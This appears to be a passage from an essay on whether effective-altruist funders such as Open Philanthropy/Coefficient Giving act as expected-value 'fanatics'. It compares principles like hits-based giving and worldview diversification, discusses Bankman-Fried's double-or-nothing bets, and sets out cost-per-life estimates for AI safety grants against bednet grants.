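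His simplest example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. BeerAdvocate, a site where people rate beers, dealt with ratings based on few reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or 3.97, and the second would score 4.70.

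Estimates of a charity's impact don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky needed a different formula. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked it out for him. Suppose experience tells you that the value of an action is usually close to 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Someone then estimates the value of a particular action at X, and the error in such estimates has a standard deviation of s. If both follow a bell curve, the action's expected value is

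X ÷ (1 + s²).

An estimate of 10 shrinks to 5 if s is 1, and to about 0.1 if s is 10.

Karnofsky applied the formula to Pascal's mugging by assuming that the error in the estimate is as large as the mugger's claim. A promise worth 10 then has an expected value of about 0.1, and a promise worth 1,000 has an expected value of about 0.001, so the offer is worth less as the mugger promises more. Donors who rely on rough estimates often try to be cautious by assuming a 99.99% chance that their estimate is completely wrong. That still leaves one ten-thousandth of the claimed value, which is enormous if the claim is large enough. Karnofsky thought the proper discount was far larger.

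His result depends on the assumption that errors grow in proportion to claims. If s stayed at 3 whatever the mugger said, the formula would divide every promise by ten, and a large enough promise would again justify paying the mugger. Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of the charity-pledge group Giving What We Can, objected in the comments that a bell curve is the wrong shape for cases like the mugging. He has a point, because a bell curve puts the chance of an action being ten standard deviations above average at less than one in 10²³, which nearly rules out extraordinary actions before anyone looks at the evidence.

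Another commenter showed that starting assumptions matter a great deal for ordinary charities too. Suppose a charity saves a life for $100 and is more cost-effective than 95% of charities treating the same disease. A typical one saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of those charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ only by a factor of ten.

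Karnofsky's 2011 argument is not an objection to maximizing expected value, and he agreed when a reader said so in the comments. Amodei added that expected value may be the right goal in principle, but that explicit calculations are usually misleading because they are too hard to do well, so intuition and rules of thumb tend to work better. Karnofsky's complaint was that donors don't know the odds. Fanaticism is a view about gambles whose odds are given, so his argument doesn't reject it.

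He made this a standard for existential risk charities in 2013, when Yudkowsky challenged him on LessWrong. He argued that donors should support such a charity if and only if it gives them good overall reasons to expect its work to help. He did not consider the high expected value of a tiny chance of success a good enough reason, but he also did not think the possibility of a vast benefit disqualified a charity.

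Some readers thought that such heavy discounting required absurd confidence that certain events would never happen. Karnofsky answered that he was discounting how much *better* one action is than another. Suppose action A seems to have one chance in 10¹⁰ of saving 10³⁰ lives, and action B has a 50% chance of saving one. By expected lives saved, A is 2 × 10²⁰ times better. But the person saved by B may go on to help others, so B also has a small chance of an enormous effect. He expected most overlooked considerations to narrow the gap in this way.

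A fanatic could accept Karnofsky's standard as good advice about evidence. The standard leaves open what a donor should do when a careful argument shows that the chance is tiny, as one arguably does for the search for the remaining large asteroids.

### Hits-based giving

By 2016, Karnofsky was defending what he called hits-based giving. Open Philanthropy said it would support work that was over 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. For example, it would be indifferent between two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing.

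Karnofsky cites Katharine McCormick, who was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He also cites the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution and so, by some accounts, saved over a billion people from starvation. One success like that could make up for many failures. At an event in New York, he imagined a philanthropist who makes ten big bets, nine of which fail "miserably and even comically" (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

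This seems very different from GiveWell's preference for strong evidence. Karnofsky acknowledged the change, listing "require a strong evidence base" and "seek a high probability of success" among the principles he would not follow when looking for hits. To guard against wishful thinking, he wanted staff to know a field deeply, or to trust someone who did. He also wanted them to consider the best and worst *plausible* outcomes of each grant, a test that a mugger's promise would presumably fail.

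Hits-based giving sets no lower limit on the probability of success, so it neither rejects fanaticism nor hedges against it. People who reject fanaticism could still adopt it, because hardly anyone thinks 10% is too small a chance to act on. The comparison with a venture capitalist's portfolio works only when each grant has a fairly high chance of success. If a funder makes 100 grants and each has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that they all fail is about 1 in 38,000. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, that rises to 99.99%.

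Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the policy, keeps the example of the two grants but is more cautious. Staff suspect that their models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, so they treat uncertainty as a practical reason to favor safer grants, even when a riskier one looks better in theory. This brings back part of the 2011 argument. They count as a hit their early support for the protein-design laboratory of David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. They also admit that their grants for gene drives, a genetic technique for suppressing mosquitoes that spread malaria, haven't yet saved any lives.

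### Worldview diversification

Karnofsky's other principle, set out in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), deals with calculations that would send all the money to one cause. Under this principle, Open Philanthropy would put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible. He used "worldview" for a set of debatable beliefs, about both facts and morality, that favors one kind of giving.

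His clearest example is about how much hens matter, not about small probabilities. GiveWell estimated that its top charity could add a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns to persuade companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens spared over 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gets two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, or one for each cent. If a hen's year matters as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the charity. If it matters a hundredth as much, they still do 100 times as much good, and if hens don't matter at all, they do none. A donor who gave the first possibility just a 1% chance, and multiplied the value of each outcome by its probability, would spend everything on hens.

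Karnofsky knew people who reasoned the same way about the far future. They thought it deserved priority even if there was more than a 99% chance that the arguments for it were misguided, because so much was at stake if the arguments were right. He objected that this reasoning left them no realistic way to change their minds. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about people who argue from arbitrarily small probabilities. Karnofsky preferred to treat the plausible worldviews as roughly similar in expected value, though he found it hard to justify this formally.

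He then argued that spreading the money could itself maximize expected value, because each cause runs out of good opportunities. For causes like AI risk, he guessed that ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and that with a tenth of the budget the best would do five units of good and the others one unit each. Putting the whole budget into the best one yields 5 × 2 = 10 units, while dividing it equally yields 5 + 9 = 14.

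The arithmetic no longer favors dividing the money if one worldview is far ahead. If the best were 1,000 times better than the others, concentrating the money on it would yield 2,000 units, while dividing it would yield only 1,009. Karnofsky conceded that an advantage of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. Longtermists claim such an advantage. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, a donation to AI safety does 40 trillion times as much good as the same donation to bednets.

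Karnofsky's other main argument doesn't require the worldviews to be close. If people with different values had to agree on how to use money before knowing which of them would be rich, they might agree that anyone who ended up with vastly more than the others should fund everybody's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. By his rough numbers, the rich person's own cause would lose about half of what it could have achieved, while the other causes would gain enormously.

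Worldview diversification is a hedge against fanaticism. It lets an argument from tiny probabilities decide how one budget is spent but not the others. This avoids the result Beckstead and Thomas describe, in which a moral theory with no ceiling on value dominates any weighted sum. But it doesn't imply that some probabilities are too small to act on, and it gives no protection within the far-future budget. According to *OpenPhil's update on cause prioritization*, the "long-termist" worldview judged grants by how much they improved the odds of a good long-term future, which is what a fanatical longtermist would want. In 2018 Open Philanthropy added that a worldview should get more money when it has outstanding opportunities by its own standards, so the size of the hedge can change.

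Alexander Berger, who is now the organization's chief executive, has defended the policy more bluntly. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* quotes him as saying that he just trusts philosophy "a little bit less". He doesn't regard a lack of philosophical rigor as a devastating objection. Philosophers will find this unsatisfying, because Berger doesn't accept the fanatic's conclusion but doesn't say which premise is false. His approach may still be a sensible way to run a foundation while philosophers disagree.

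### Coefficient Giving's statements since 2025

The organization kept both principles when it became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but it now defends diversification differently. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* names four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. It mainly argues that these have no common scale. If that is right, no number of future lives can outweigh a child with malaria, because the two can't be measured against each other. Staff accept that they will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard", though they might change their approach if one worldview came to look overwhelmingly better.

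They describe the catastrophic-risk worldview as focused on "low-probability but high-impact events". Yudkowsky and other advocates have objected for years to that description of AI risk.

Berger explained in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in late 2025 how the two principles fit together. Within an area such as global health, staff try to use shared units and do as much good as they can with the money. Between areas, they divide the budget according to how much weight they give each worldview. So they maximize expected value within each worldview, but not across all of them.

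Even within the catastrophic-risk budget, staff don't seem to multiply small probabilities by large payoffs in the way critics have in mind. When Coefficient Giving announced its new name, it explained that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is "less illuminating" where the goal is something like reducing the probability of bioterrorism. Staff rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and ranking grants against each other. This avoids false precision, but it also means that a rule against relying on tiny probabilities would have nothing to apply to, since nobody needs to estimate a grant's chance of averting a catastrophe.

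In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that the organization had no single theory of how to make AI go well and was spreading its funding across work that seemed useful in many possible futures. He admitted he had at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that rapid progress in AI had surprised him year after year.

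In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, explained the reasons for a large expansion in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. She wrote that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years and that "the world isn't ready for it". She thought most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took longer to arrive. She also expected a wave of new donations to the field and wanted organizations to be ready to use them. She argues from a danger that may be close and from good projects that need money, as Yudkowsky would want, and doesn't appeal to the number of people who might live in the distant future.

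### The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Two smaller funders have relied more on the judgment of individuals. The Long-Term Future Fund opened in 2017 and its managers closed it in 2026. It was part of EA Funds, which pools donations from effective altruists. According to Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund*, its published aim was to "positively influence the long-term trajectory of civilization" by addressing global catastrophic risks, especially from AI and pandemics. It also promoted longtermist ideas. In 2020 its advisers included Beckstead, whose thesis had started much of the philosophical debate about fanaticism.

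The fund's criteria thus committed it to valuing the far future but did not specify how small a chance of affecting that future was worth funding. Its managers decided case by case. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund relied mostly on people who spent less than half their time on grants and the rest doing the kind of work they funded.

EA Funds replaced it with a fund devoted to AI. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* warns donors that "most grants will return little or nothing" and that an occasional big success has to make up for the rest. It adds that anyone who disagrees with this approach may have a good reason not to donate. Most grants will be below $150,000, and a first grant of $25,000 often makes a pilot project possible.

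That $25,000 may have a very good chance of getting the pilot started, but on Greaves and MacAskill's figures it has about one chance in four billion of averting an AI catastrophe. When funders say that most of their grants will fail, they usually mean that the grants won't achieve their immediate aims, such as starting a pilot. That kind of failure is far less common than failing to avert a catastrophe.

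The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes other people's donations and makes no grants itself. Its main donor has been Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. For its 2026 round, the fund hoped that grants in the main track would together support "fairness, freedom, and many other values essential for humanity's survival and flourishing". This aim is broader than the Long-Term Future Fund's, and people can share it without accepting longtermism. Neither fund's statement of aims mentions a minimum probability of success.

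The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines evaluators' opinions in an unusual way. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve people evaluated applications for Tallinn in 2025, including Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who run MIRI. *Closing the LTFF* describes a newer funding round that uses the same system. Each evaluator ranks the projects, and each donor decides which evaluators to follow and what share of the money each one directs. An evaluator who accepted fanaticism would direct only that share. This resembles worldview diversification, except that donors divide control of the money among people with different views, and nobody has to define a worldview.

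### Bankman-Fried's double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, came closer than any other major funder to publicly accepting fanaticism. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which listed AI among its main interests. Beckstead ran the fund, and MacAskill advised it.

Bankman-Fried described his attitude to risk on Twitter in December 2020. He imagined someone with $100,000 who can bet any part of it on a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. Under the Kelly criterion, a gambler's rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run, that person should bet about $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would bet more like $50,000 because his utility was closer to linear, meaning he thought the last dollar he gave away would do nearly as much good as the first.

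In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen put a harder case to Bankman-Fried on a podcast. Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, assuming that the two Earths couldn't interact, since otherwise people might have settled the second one anyway. Cowen asked whether repeated bets wouldn't lead him into nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that they wouldn't necessarily, because they might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

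Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if it is | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | about 1 in 700,000 | about 1 million | 1.49 |
| 100 | about 1 in 10²⁹ | about 10³⁰ | 7.24 |

The odds in a single round are nearly even, so agreeing to play once isn't fanatical. But agreeing in advance to 100 rounds means giving up a world that certainly exists for about one chance in 10²⁹ of a much larger one. Someone who would agree to any number of rounds accepts that trade at every probability above zero. A player who never stops will end up with nothing, even though playing each round looked better than stopping. A fanatic can avoid this by fixing the number of rounds beforehand, but no number is best, since adding one more always raises the expected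 value.

Bankman-Fried never stated fanaticism as a general principle, and he was answering a hypothetical question. But Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified at his trial in October 2023 that he had talked about being happy to flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world more than twice as good.

A donor can maximize expected value and still refuse such a bet with money. If ten times the money does twice the good, as Karnofsky guesses, doubling a budget does only about 1.23 times the good. A 51% chance of doubling it is then worth about 0.63 times the good the current budget does. The disagreement with Bankman-Fried over money is partly about how much money good causes can use well. That disagreement doesn't arise in Cowen's game, where the prize is whole Earths.

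FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team, including Beckstead and MacAskill, had resigned the day before and condemned any deception by the company's leaders. On the day of the bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote on Twitter that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. In 2024, MacAskill doubted that Bankman-Fried had calculated that fraud was worth the risk, citing research that suggests white-collar criminals rarely calculate so carefully.

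Karnofsky warned in September 2022, two months before FTX's collapse, that maximizing any one thing is perilous. Berger repeated the warning three years later in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, quoting Karnofsky that maximizing is "a terrible idea unless you're really sure you have the right X".

These statements condemn dishonesty and single-minded maximizing, but they don't address whether an honest donor should accept a long series of favorable bets that will almost certainly end in ruin, which is the part of Bankman-Fried's thinking that bears on fanaticism. Karnofsky argued in 2016 that philanthropists can be risk neutral because failing to do any good has no special penalty comparable to bankruptcy. Coefficient Giving still makes that argument, though it relies on dividing its budget between worldviews to keep any one bet from taking all the money.

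## What the grants show

A donor who accepted fanaticism and maximized expected value across a whole budget would give almost everything to the projects with the largest possible payoffs, however unlikely. Such a donor would buy no bednets, because saving a few thousand lives has less expected value than even a minute chance of saving trillions. A consistent anti-fanatic would fund only programmes with a substantial chance of success, which would include bednets and might include AI safety as a whole. A donor whose case for AI safety doesn't depend on astronomical stakes would fund it only where it does at least as much for people alive now, or soon to be, as the same money would do elsewhere.

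### Spending by cause

Greaves and MacAskill put Coefficient Giving's AI spending at under $30 million a year in 2021. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, after committing $352 million in August alone, it expected to commit over $1 billion that year, more than thirty times the 2021 figure.

Its spending on global health has grown at a similar pace since 2025. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) estimates that about half of the roughly $1 billion the funder gave in 2025 went to reducing catastrophic risks, 35% to global health and 10% to animal welfare. In July 2026, the funder raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026).

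| Coefficient Giving's spending | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| Global health | No comparable figure | About $350 million | $1 billion through GiveWell, plus other grants |
| Animal welfare | No comparable figure | About $100 million | Growing, but no total yet |

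AI safety and global health each got about $350 million in 2025, and each will probably get at least $1 billion in 2026, which is not how a fanatic would divide the money.

Coefficient Giving's largest grant ever is for bednets. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced that it and GiveWell were giving $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, including $212 million from Coefficient Giving. In *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, GiveWell estimates that the nets will avert about 67,000 deaths, which works out to about $4,100 per death averted. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organization that will research how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

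Some other funders are much more specialized. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025, all of it to global health, and expects its 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million in 2025, with 86% going to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The Fund's split is close to what a fanatic would choose, but a donor who expects AI to kill everyone within a few decades would also choose it, even without caring about the distant future.

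Moore estimates that all the organizations in the movement gave a total of about $2 billion in 2025. Roughly half went to global health, 30% to catastrophic risks (up from 20% a year earlier) and 10% to animal welfare. The balance may be shifting toward AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin* expects funders to give about $1.8 billion to the field in 2026, including $350 million through the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. These figures are best guesses, and some of the money may be counted twice.

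### What a million dollars buys

Funders and researchers often express the value of this work as the cost of reducing existential risk by 0.01%, or one chance in 10,000. If that reduction costs $100 million, $1 million buys a hundredth of it, or one chance in a million.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, described the organization's own estimate in a 2021 interview with the careers group 80,000 Hours. She and her colleagues wanted to know how much good their "last dollar" would do, meaning the money they would spend after funding everything better. As Nuño Sempere records in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, the answer was $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for a 0.01% reduction. A $1 million grant then has a chance of

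0.01% × ($1 million ÷ $20 billion) = 1 in 200 million.

The estimate was for research on responding faster to new pathogens, an area that could absorb a lot of money. Cotra considered the estimate conservative and thought work on AI did more good per dollar.

Later that year, a forum user called Linch asked how much effective altruists should be willing to pay for a 0.01% reduction in existential risk. Linch's answer, based on a gut feeling about the grants available, was $100 million to $1 billion. At that rate, $1 million would buy a reduction of between one in 10 million and one in a million. Linch would also have paid $100,000 for a reduction of one in 10 million, provided the estimate was solid. This implies that Linch thought value scales with probability, with no cut-off at one in 10 million.

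Sempere estimated the cost of reducing existential risk through AI safety research from the whole field's spending and results. He assumed that 300 to 10,000 people had worked in the field for an average of three to seven years, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year each, and had together reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. This put the cost of a 0.01% reduction between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion, with the high end almost 700 times the low end. SoGive, the charity research group that commissioned the work, suspected that the field was smaller and had reduced the risk more than he assumed.

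The table below converts these estimates, along with those of Greaves and MacAskill and of the forecaster Eli Lifland. The last column multiplies each chance by the 8 billion people alive today.

| Source of the estimate | Cost of a 0.01% reduction | Chance that $1 million averts catastrophe | Expected lives saved among people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's last dollar | $20 billion | 1 in 200 million | 40 |
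| Greaves and MacAskill, AI | $10 billion | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| Linch | $100 million to $1 billion | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 800 to 8,000 |
| Lifland, AI | $300 million | 1 in 3 million | 2,700 |
| Sempere, AI | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 12.5 million | 640 to 440,000 |

These numbers measure different things. Sempere points out that the most a donor would pay for something can be far more than its price. He would pay at least $6,000 for good headphones if he had to, but he can buy excellent ones for under $500. Open Philanthropy's $20 billion and Linch's range are closer to the most a donor should pay. If good projects cost less than that, a typical grant has a better chance than the table suggests.

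He also proposed an upper limit on what anyone should pay to reduce existential risk. He imagined a project employing 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years that reduces the risk from 100% to zero. With 32 million people paid $63,000 a year for 16 years, for example, it would cost about $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion for each 0.01%. He thought a much higher price was a sign of gross inefficiency, because at that price humanity couldn't remove the danger even if it devoted itself to the task. Open Philanthropy's last-dollar figure and the figure from Greaves and MacAskill are both above his central estimate of $3 billion, though within his range of uncertainty.

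By Linch's range of estimates, the $160 million for Resolution has between a 1 in 62,500 and a 1 in 6,250 chance of averting a catastrophe, and Coefficient Giving's whole AI budget for 2026 has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance. The 1 in 2,000 chance that Yudkowsky rejected falls within the range for the budget. An anti-fanatic who judged ten years of spending together would get a chance up to ten times as high. Whether the budget matches the anti-fanatic's prediction therefore depends on how much of the work they count as one programme and whose estimate they believe.

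### Counting only people alive today

At the bednet grant's current price of about $4,100 per life, $1 million averts about 243 deaths. To match that in expected lives saved, counting only the 8 billion people alive today, $1 million spent on AI safety needs about a 1 in 33 million chance of averting extinction. Linch's, Lifland's and Sempere's estimates are all above that level. Greaves and MacAskill's conservative estimate and the estimate for Open Philanthropy's last dollar are below it.

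At $20 billion for a 0.01 percentage point reduction in extinction risk, a donor pays $25,000 for each present life saved, about six times the price with bednets. Anyone who prefers that to bednets must value something besides saving people alive today, most likely future generations. Counting about 50 billion people in total, including the 8 billion alive now, would be enough to justify the preference, so it doesn't require believing in a vast future.

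*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (Lifland, 2022) compares causes by their estimated cost per life saved, giving no weight to future people. Several effective altruists, including Nanda, had argued in posts that people could put existential risk first without caring about future generations, and Lifland suspected that this was too convenient.

| Cause | Main assumption | Cost per present life saved, or the equivalent |
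|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | Ten times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities | $450 |
| Pandemics | About 100 times better than a published conservative estimate | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% chance of a war that kills 5 billion | $1,250 |
| Global health | GiveWell's estimate at the time | $4,500 |

For AI, the calculation is $3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 10% × 1%), or $375. AI safety looks twelve times better than global health, but Lifland said the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100, so he treated all the causes as roughly equal. The animal welfare figure also depends heavily on how much an animal's life matters compared with a person's. He concluded that people who put existential risk far ahead of everything else probably do care about future generations.

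Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, commented that he expected donors to spend at least tens of billions of dollars on existential risk over the next few decades, and thought additional money would then do 10 to 100 times less good than the first billion. That would raise Lifland's figure for AI to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life, which is slightly cheaper than bednets at best.

The field has since grown a great deal. If ten times the money does twice the good, as Karnofsky guessed, then an extra dollar does about a twelfth as much good when the field spends $1 billion a year as when it spends $30 million. If Lifland's estimate of $375 per life was right at the lower level of spending, the cost is now a little over $4,300, very close to the cost of saving a life with bednets. Another commenter had worked on analyses in which AI safety saved present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's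 charities, but only for the first $3 billion or so. At the 2026 rate, funders would spend that in less than two years.

Other changes may have made grants more effective. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter that more capable AI systems had made practical safety research easier, and that the main obstacles were now a lack of funding and talent rather than of useful research ideas. The estimates also depend on when a catastrophe would happen. One of Lifland's readers noted that over a century, future people gradually replace those alive today, so a catastrophe in 2100 would kill few people now living. If it happened within ten years, nearly all its victims would be people already alive, and the estimates would need much less correction.

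Some of the spending is hard to explain even if donors care only about present lives. A commenter under Lifland's post, apparently Scott Alexander, pointed out that the movement was spending more on global health than on AI risk and animal welfare combined, although both looked about ten times better in the table. He thought effective altruists weren't following even short-term reasoning to its logical conclusion, let alone long-term reasoning.

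### Asteroids and infinite payoffs

If funders favored remote possibilities, one might expect them to spend heavily on asteroids, which are far less likely than AI to cause a catastrophe. The best-known spending on asteroids is NASA's $71 million for the Spaceguard Survey, and Greaves and MacAskill thought that the organizations working on the remaining asteroid risk could use substantially more money.

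But a fanatic has no reason to fund asteroid detection while AI projects are available. On their figures, spending $1 million to find the remaining large asteroids has about one chance in 360 trillion of averting extinction, 3.6 million times less than spending the same money on AI. If the whole risk from asteroids this century is one in a million, removing it is worth a hundredth as much as a 0.01% reduction. At Linch's prices, that is $1 million to $10 million, while the search would cost up to $1.2 billion. Both fanatics and anti-fanatics would therefore recommend spending little on asteroids.

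Governments don't follow expected value closely either. In 2022, *Future Matters*, a newsletter about longtermism, reported a warning from the researchers Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani that humanity spends significant sums preparing for asteroids but very little preparing for enormous volcanic eruptions, which are much more likely. They expect such an eruption roughly every 14,000 years, or about a 0.7% chance per century, though it wouldn't necessarily cause extinction.

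Donors also seem to have been cautious about some less remote dangers. In a discussion of *Historical EA funding data* (2025), one reader suspected that almost all the money for catastrophic risks went to AI, with a little for pandemics and practically nothing for the rest. The author checked Open Philanthropy's grants and found that funding for the other areas had held roughly steady. This puzzled the reader, because several well-known organizations had shrunk, including ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster that blocks the sun.

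Research on infinite payoffs would be a better test, because a fanatic should care about the largest payoffs even when AI work offers better odds. Moore's breakdown has no separate category for this research, but small grants for it could be among the roughly 5% of the total, or $100 million, that is unknown or hard to classify. Any such spending is clearly a small part of the total. But a fanatic could still put civilization's survival first, as Beckstead and Thomas suggest.

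### Why the same funder pays for bednets and AI safety

Moral uncertainty, which Coefficient Giving handles through worldview diversification, played only a small part in the 2026 funding increase for GiveWell. Coefficient Giving says that Berger regards GiveWell's safer grants as "a modestly valuable additional form of worldview diversification", while Otis Reid, who runs its global health work, thinks the ordinary cost-effectiveness comparison already covers this.

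Staff lowered their standard from a year of healthy life for about $50 to a year for $100. They did so mainly because they expect much more money for global health in the coming years, both from Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, and from other donors. They would rather fund good projects now than wait until the field has more money than it can use well. They also considered the wishes of Good Ventures, which has long wanted to spend faster.

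The prospect of advanced AI also gave them a reason to buy bednets sooner. Staff think its safe arrival could make the world so much richer that poor countries will need less help, so money for global health may do more good today. Expecting AI to transform the world soon therefore raises spending in both budgets.

A shortage of good AI projects could explain part of the division. GiveWell's charities can absorb hundreds of millions of dollars with little extra work from Coefficient Giving, while new AI organizations need founders, staff and close attention from grantmakers. Berger warned in March 2026 that AI spending might not increase dramatically that year, because helping to create new organizations takes so much staff time. Six months later, Coefficient Giving was on track to nearly triple its AI spending, after staff sped up decisions and encouraged groups they trusted to expand. Twelve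 days after a first conversation, they approved $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Coefficient Giving says staff time still limits its AI work more than anything else.

For a fanatic, a shortage of good projects wouldn't justify buying bednets. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, their example AI project is 40 trillion times better than bednets, so a project a million times worse than their example would still be 40 million times better than bednets. If no such project existed, the donor could save the money until one did. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that governments could do something similar with a fund that would pay out only when a good opportunity to help the far future appeared.

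The shortage is a much better explanation if the donor cares mainly about people alive today. Such a donor would fund AI safety until the next $1 million had less than about one chance in 33 million of averting catastrophe, and then buy bednets. One would expect that rule to produce large budgets for both causes. Berger describes the organization's usual approach similarly, as trying to make the last dollar do equal good within causes and "sometimes" across them. But the organization doesn't publish a comparison of AI safety and bednets on a common scale, so outsiders can't check whether the division follows the rule.

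Eric Dalva argued on the EA Forum that the $1 billion for GiveWell was a mistake, because donations to AI safety, biosecurity and several other causes had a much higher expected return over ten years. Someone replied that Coefficient Giving had so much money that funding bednets might not take money from anything else. Another person cited Moskovitz's statement that budgets were surging in every category. This reassured Dalva, who had assumed that the money would come out of the other causes.

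### What the records leave out

The public records are incomplete. According to a reply to Dalva, Coefficient Giving used to publish an overview of its grants but now lists only selected ones. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* thought Coefficient Giving's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The post first reported a steady decline in the movement's grantmaking since 2022, but its author withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied better figures. The largest funder puts its own AI total for 2025 at $351 million, while the *AI safety funder bulletin* puts it at $400 million.

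Even a complete list of grants wouldn't include the reasons for them. Suppose three donors each give $1 million to the same AI safety laboratory, so their grants look identical in the records. One multiplies a tiny chance by 10²⁴ future lives, another thinks the field as a whole has a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the third is worried about their own children.

Rejected proposals would reveal more than the grants do. An anti-fanatic would reject a project with enormous expected value because its chance of success was too small, while a fanatic would fund it if nothing better was available. Coefficient Giving says it expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, but its stated reason is to concentrate on its most important bets. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone has submitted a proposal that a fanatic and an anti-fanatic would treat differently.

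A large foundation's budget is also a compromise among donors, executives and programme staff who disagree. If half of them were fanatics and the other half cared only about people alive today, they might well settle on $1 billion for AI safety and $1 billion for bednets.
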